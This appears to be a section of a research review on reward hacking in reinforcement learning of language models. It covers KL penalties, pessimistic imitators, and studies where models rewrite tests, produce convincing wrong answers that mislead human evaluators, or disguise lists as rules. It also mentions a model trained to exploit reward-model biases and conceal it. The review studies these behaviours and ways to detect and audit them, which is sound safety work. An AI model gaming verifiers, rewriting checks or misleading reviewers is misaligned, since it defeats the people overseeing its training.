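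### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

Real imitators can also make the opposite mistake of ruling out too much. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate expert movements in simulated control tasks, including a robot hand that opens a door. Each network predicted an average action and a standard deviation. The standard deviation should have grown far from the demonstrations, where the network had no data, but it shrank almost to zero.

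A KL penalty then becomes very large in unfamiliar states. Suppose a policy's average action differs from the reference's by 0.1 and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats. If the reference's standard deviation falls to 0.01, the divergence rises to 97 nats. The penalty therefore pulls the policy strongly toward the reference's prediction in the states where that prediction is worst. Rudner and colleagues found that training became slow and unstable.

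Such a reference might block an exploit, but it would block improvements just as firmly, and the behavior it predicts may itself be unsafe. Rudner and colleagues instead propose a reference that becomes more uncertain further from the demonstrations. This made training much more effective, but it also makes the reference more like the open-minded imitator in the theorem, whose uncertainty a policy can exploit. A developer who wants both safety and good training needs a reference that distinguishes what the demonstrator might do from what the demonstrator does.

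### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference of this kind, based on Cohen's earlier work on imitation. The reference is an imitator that ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator queries a person about what to do.

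The medical model from earlier shows the difference. Suppose two hypotheses about a doctor are equally likely and both survive the cut:

| | Brief answer | Thorough answer | Fabricated answer | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis B | 80% | 15% | 5% | |
| Ordinary average | 85% | 12.5% | 2.5% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

A policy held near the ordinary average could amplify the 2.5 percent, but one within any finite KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator cannot fabricate an answer.

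The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true hypothesis's starting weight, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ that hypothesis is never discarded. As long as it remains, the pessimistic imitator gives no action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so any upper limit on the divergence from the imitator also applies to the demonstrator. Without this property, the limit might not carry over, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

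A person has to be available to answer the imitator's requests. Cohen's earlier work proves that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all steps, is finite, so requests become rarer over time. But the probability could still fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and no limit on the eventual total. The guarantee also depends on how the demonstrator behaves. If the people who wrote the training text sometimes fabricated citations, the pessimistic imitator can fabricate them too.

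Cohen and colleagues reported no experiments because nobody could compute this imitator when they proposed it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important hypothesis.

No practical version of the imitator seems to have appeared since. A related idea is to make the reward model pessimistic instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained with such a reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas the penalty helped a great deal with the original reward model. This avoids the problem of an imperfect reference by not using one, but it works only if the reward model is pessimistic about the answers it would otherwise overrate.

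### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

An exploit can enter the reference through the training examples as well as through an imitator's uncertainty. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens, using a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model edits two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic is correct. The model can therefore hack by rewriting the test or changing the target.

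The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is a common way to prepare training data. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, but it had sometimes rewritten the test when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2 percent of the examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models, and only two learned to hack. They then trained the other six to imitate o4-mini's examples and applied reinforcement learning again. These models still almost never hacked at the start of this second round, but most learned to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked 96.3 percent of the time when it always chose its most likely token. Its true reward fell as it hacked more, so it was losing a skill it already had.

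The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas a smaller model that had learned to hack without the examples changed the target number. The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3 percent in the original model to 38 percent after both stages. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked, even with the same examples.

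Khalifa and colleagues don't report a KL penalty, so their experiment doesn't show how well one would have worked. Under the bound on exploit frequency, a policy that hacks 96 percent of the time must be at least 13.1 nats from a reference that hacks one time in a million. If imitating the examples raises the reference's rate to 1 in 100, the minimum distance falls to 4.3 nats. Developers often use the model from this imitation stage as the reference, so its hacks count as trusted behavior under the penalty.

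Even the best policy under a KL penalty can make rare hacks common when problems differ in difficulty. On each problem, it preserves the reference's ratio of hacks to honest solutions, as in the earlier pass/fail example. For instance, a reference might solve an easy problem honestly 60 percent of the time and a hard one 0.1 percent of the time, and hack each 1 percent of the time. Hacks then make up about 3 percent of the reference's passing answers. With a very weak penalty, nearly every answer from the trained policy passes, so it hacks the easy problem 1.6 percent of the time and the hard one 91 percent of the time, which makes nearly half of its answers hacks.

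Real training departs from this ideal because the same network handles every problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured the effect in a network small enough for them to calculate the probability of every answer. The network learned 64 multiplication problems, and the answer checker also accepted one particular wrong answer to each. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13 percent of the network's accepted answers to a typical problem were wrong.

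When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training without a KL penalty reduced this share to 2.5 percent. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16 percent, but it varied widely between runs, and the median run fell slightly below the starting level. With triple the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, the share no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong answer.

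Li and colleagues explain this by how an update on one problem affects the others. An update on a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, while an update on one that rejects it makes it less likely. An exploit that works on many problems therefore gets reinforced by updates on all of them. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle in *Countdown-Code*, which may help explain why it spread so fast there. That is a guess, because a toy network with about 100,000 parameters may be a poor guide to a language model with billions.

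The most effective remedy in *Countdown-Code* was to clean up the reference by removing every hacked example before the imitation stage. When Khalifa and colleagues did this and repeated the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate stayed near zero and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried. They had to check the true reward only once, on a fixed set of examples, which was easy here because a short program can verify the arithmetic.

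## Can an exploit that looks normal be detected and removed?

Most tasks have no program like the one that identified every hack in *Countdown-Code*, so somebody has to notice an exploit before anyone can remove it.

### The argument from repair

An exploit does harm until the designers notice it and fix the reward. They will soon notice a robot that vibrates its feet, but a robot that walks laps of the lobby might stay in service for months. If the vibration does 10 units of damage a day for two days and the laps do 1 unit a day for 100 days, the laps do 100 units of damage in total, compared with 20 for the vibration. So a behavior prior that replaces a bizarre exploit with a milder, natural-looking one can leave the designers worse off.

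Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers contain an exploit, and a reviewer reads 100 answers. If the reviewer recognizes the exploit every time, the chance of finding at least one is 99 percent. If the reviewer recognizes it one time in ten, the chance is 39 percent.

There are good objections to this argument. Noticing an exploit doesn't guarantee that engineers will fix it. If they respond to the vibration by adding a style reward, the robot still earns its reward for speed. Some visible exploits also do their damage immediately, for example by breaking the robot. And designers can count the rooms the robot checks instead of relying on how its behavior looks.

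Nobody seems to have measured whether natural-looking exploits survive longer than odd-looking ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that the true reward is usually unavailable for a single output, so researchers infer hacking from later evaluations, held-out tests or anecdotes. The available evidence addresses the narrower questions of whether people miss trained models' errors and whether data from training could reveal them.

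### Do trained models mislead the people who check them?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note that developers can usually spot a badly trained model by checking a few examples, but not if the examples mislead the developers too. The researchers tested whether training on human preferences produces a model whose outputs mislead people in this way.

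In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved programming problems and received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

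They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Percent | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
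| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0 | 46.7 | 29.6 |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1 | 70.2 | 47.9 |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set.

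When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed proxy caused the effect, not reinforcement learning itself. They followed common practice for this kind of training, which usually includes a KL penalty, but none of their comparisons varies the penalty, so the results don't show that a behavior prior contributed.

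They also tried to detect wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on the model from this study, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. This difference is a reason for caution about tests on models with planted exploits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, released for testing detection methods. The researchers trained it to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it does so.

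A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the main result. They reviewed the code and attribute much of the effect to serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to hack. In the question-answering task, the reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. The policy was given passages cut so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

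So the study is weak evidence about ordinary training but better evidence about reviewers. The figures for approved wrong outputs come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, and people approved many more of the later errors. Even if the training was unrealistic, it produced errors that people were more likely to miss.

### Lists disguised as rules

A pass/fail verifier can't produce the enormous scores behind catastrophic Goodhart, but models can still exploit it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a short logical rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The verifier checked only whether the rule put each given train in the right group, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

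To catch these lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed after the renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest quarter of tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
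| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% |

The researchers conclude that shortcuts are specific to reasoning models trained on checkable rewards, because the models they believe had no such training never took one. But OLMo-3 had this training and took none, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took 13. One small model, GPT-5 nano, took almost three-quarters of all the shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, but it also solved many more tasks without them. In the hardest quarter of tasks, its shortcuts rose from 0 to 59 between low and high reasoning effort, and its real solutions rose from about 20 to 110.

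Some shortcuts were plain lists, which any reader would recognize as shortcuts. Others were written as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has this car, or that car," and so on through the cars of all the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may favor concealment, but the evidence is weak, because a model that has learned to write rules might put a list into that form by default. Either way, a quick reader could mistake such a list for a real rule.

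They also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original verifier and one with the renaming check. With the original verifier, the original score and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the other leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared with the renaming check. The true reward stopped improving but didn't fall, so this exploit doesn't quite meet the definition of reward hacking used here. The experiment also doesn't test a behavior prior, because the two runs differed only in the verifier.

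### When the share of hacks grows

*Wrong the Same Way* describes two competing accounts of imperfect verifiers. On one, training tolerates their mistakes and any hacking comes from the starting model. On the other, training amplifies hacking. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition under which either can happen. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.)

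They divide answers into correct answers, *hacks* (wrong answers that the verifier accepts), and rejected answers, and they assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability of a hack. The proxy reward is $p = p_G + p_H$, the true reward is $p_G$, and the hacked share is $q = p_H/p$.

Since $p_G = p(1-q)$, its rate of change during training is

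$$\dot{p}_G = (1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q},$$

where a dot means change over time. The model gains correct answers as more of its answers pass, and loses them as hacks make up more of the passing answers. Correctness falls when the loss exceeds the gain.

Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the groups are related inside the network. For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more likely fastest. With $s_N$ for rejected answers, the hacked share grows exactly when

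$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 \;>\; 0.$$

The second term is never negative. It arises because training reinforces hacks in proportion to how often they occur. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if hacks have even more of whatever distinguishes correct answers from rejected ones. For example, if correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones and hacks are longer still, a model that learns to write longer answers will drift toward hacks.

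Moya and colleagues tested this in a small simulated task with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. At the start, two-thirds of the policy's answers passed, the first term was −1 and the second was $4q$, so the hacked share should grow if it begins above 25 percent. Correctness rose when the hacked share began at 10 percent, rose and then fell when it began at 30 percent, and fell throughout when it began at 50 percent. The proxy reward rose in all three cases.

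The rejected answers matter too. The researchers kept the initial hacked share at 30 percent and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which moved the first term to −3 or +1. Correctness kept rising when the term was −3 but soon began to fall when it was +1. So a verifier's error rate alone doesn't determine whether training will amplify its errors.

### Three limits on what training data can reveal

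Suppose a customer orders programs that read dates, and the only tests use dates such as 01/01 and 02/02. Programs that read the day first and programs that read the month first all pass. A British customer wants the day first, so the month-first programs are hacks, and the reverse is true for an American customer.

Everything that training records is the same in both cases, including the prompts, the programs, the test results and the gradients. Moya and colleagues prove this step by step. Both runs start from the same policy. If they have been identical so far and use the same random choices, they sample the same programs, get the same test results and make the same update, so they stay identical. From this they derive three limits on any method that uses only the training record:

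- **Detection.** The customer might also accept either format, in which case there are no hacks. The record would still be the same, so a monitor raises the alarm just as often when there are no hacks as when there are.
- **Identification.** Even if a monitor knows that some programs are hacks, it makes the same guess about a particular program for both customers. One of those guesses is wrong.
- **Selective control.** This means making hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely. An update that makes month-first programs rarer removes hacks for the British customer and correct programs for the American one.

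The general proof swaps the labels "correct" and "hack" on every accepted answer. The verifier would accept the same answers under either labeling, so more training data from it can't help distinguish hacks from correct answers.

### What a KL penalty adds

In an appendix, Moya and colleagues apply this argument to behavior priors. Suppose training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient of the proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The penalized objective can't fall, and the proxy reward can't exceed 1, so

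$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{1 - p_{\text{start}}}{\beta}, \qquad |p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}},$$

where $p_{\text{start}}$ is the reference's pass rate and $p_{H,\text{ref}}$ is how often it hacks. If the reference passes 60 percent of the time and $\beta = 20$, the KL divergence stays below 0.02 nats and hacks can become at most 10 percentage points more common. (For a reference that hacks once in 1,000 answers, the earlier bound on exploit frequency is tighter and gives about 1.2 percent.) With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and is useless.

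A strong penalty can therefore keep hacks rare if the reference rarely hacks. But the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so training makes the same update for the British and the American customer. The penalty can't guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers.

The same holds for gradient regularization, which did better than a KL penalty in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. If a verifier accepts everything, the reward gradient is zero and this method does nothing, however many answers are wrong. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, gradient regularization made hacks more common. They say this doesn't contradict the earlier results, because those experiments covered particular tasks and the theory relies on extra assumptions about the true reward.

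### How far the limits reach

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of correct labels. Detection may still work on a particular task, because people usually know something about what a correct answer looks like. A programmer who sees a model rewrite the tests can tell this is cheating without an audit. Helff and colleagues' renaming check also avoids these limits, because it needs no labels, only the knowledge that a real rule can't depend on the trains' names. It would miss other shortcuts, though, such as a list that describes each eastbound train by its colors and shapes.

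The choice of reference can also supply information about correctness. Moya and colleagues compare the two sets of labels with the same reference, as if it were unrelated to what the customer wants. But developers normally choose a reference because they trust the people who wrote its training examples. If those people worked for British customers, the reference will mostly write day-first programs, and staying close to it will favor the correct format.

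Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee relies on this kind of assumption. Suppose a reference solves problems honestly 9 percent of the time and games the tests 1 percent of the time. The correlation between passing and being correct is 0.94. If we swap the labels, so that the 1 percent is correct and the 9 percent games the tests, the correlation falls to 0.30. A developer who assumes a correlation of at least 0.5 has already ruled out the second case. The guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption, which the verifier's results can't confirm.

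### Audits as added information

An *audit* shows whether a particular accepted answer is correct. One such label would settle the date format question. In general, each audit rules out every set of labels inconsistent with its result.

One way to use audits is to subtract an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that an audit exposes as a hack. This correction can also make correct answers less likely, because they often have a lot in common with hacks. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate. The pass rate is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a hack, so any probability that the remaining correction takes from hacks must go to correct answers.

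The correction also has to be strong enough. Let $g$ be the gradient of the pass rate, $h$ the gradient of the hack probability, and $h_\perp$ the part of $h$ at right angles to $g$. If the audits cover every hack that the policy produces, hacks become rarer and correct answers more common whenever

$$\lambda\,\|h_\perp\|^2 > h \cdot g.$$

The right side is how fast ordinary training would increase the probability of hacks. The condition describes a single moment, so a correction that works now can become too weak as the policy changes.

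In the simulated task, the researchers started with correct answers, hacks and rejected answers equally likely, and audited every accepted answer. With the full method, hacks became rarer and correct answers more common throughout training. With the simple correction, hacks and correct answers both became rarer at first. Without any correction, hacks became more common. When the policy was a small neural network, hacks remained common at the end of training if audits covered only a small fraction of them, but almost disappeared if audits covered more.

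They also tested a language model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected answers, and then applied reinforcement learning.

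| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| No audits | 2.2% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |
| All accepted answers audited | 97.2% |

Without audits, the model passed the verifier 99.4 percent of the time, so its reward was high even though almost all its answers were wrong. The gain from auditing is impressive, but this task is easy to audit because it has one obvious exploit and a program can label every answer without error. In a large training run, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would be expensive if people had to do it.

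Developers can check for hacking more cheaply with another model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint of a math training run. When one trained verifier supplied the reward, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 steps, which exposed the hacking. This works only if the second grader doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that running an extra reward model or judge throughout training takes more memory and computing time.

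Developers can also look for flaws in the verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see where it fails. It looks for defects such as a verifier that accepts printed output as proof that the code works. If developers find and fix such a defect before training, the model can't exploit it, however natural the exploit would have looked. But they can only fix the defects that the generated inputs reveal.

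Human auditors can miss the same convincing errors that mislead other reviewers. Suppose a model produces clumsy hacks, which auditors recognize 90 percent of the time, and convincing ones, which they recognize 30 percent of the time. Every hack earns 1 point from the verifier and loses 2 points if an auditor recognizes it. If auditors check every accepted answer, clumsy hacks earn an average of −0.8 points and convincing ones earn 0.4. Rejected answers earn nothing, so training can still favor convincing hacks over honest failures. Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower the average for convincing hacks to −0.2, but correct answers that auditors mistake for hacks would also lose more points.
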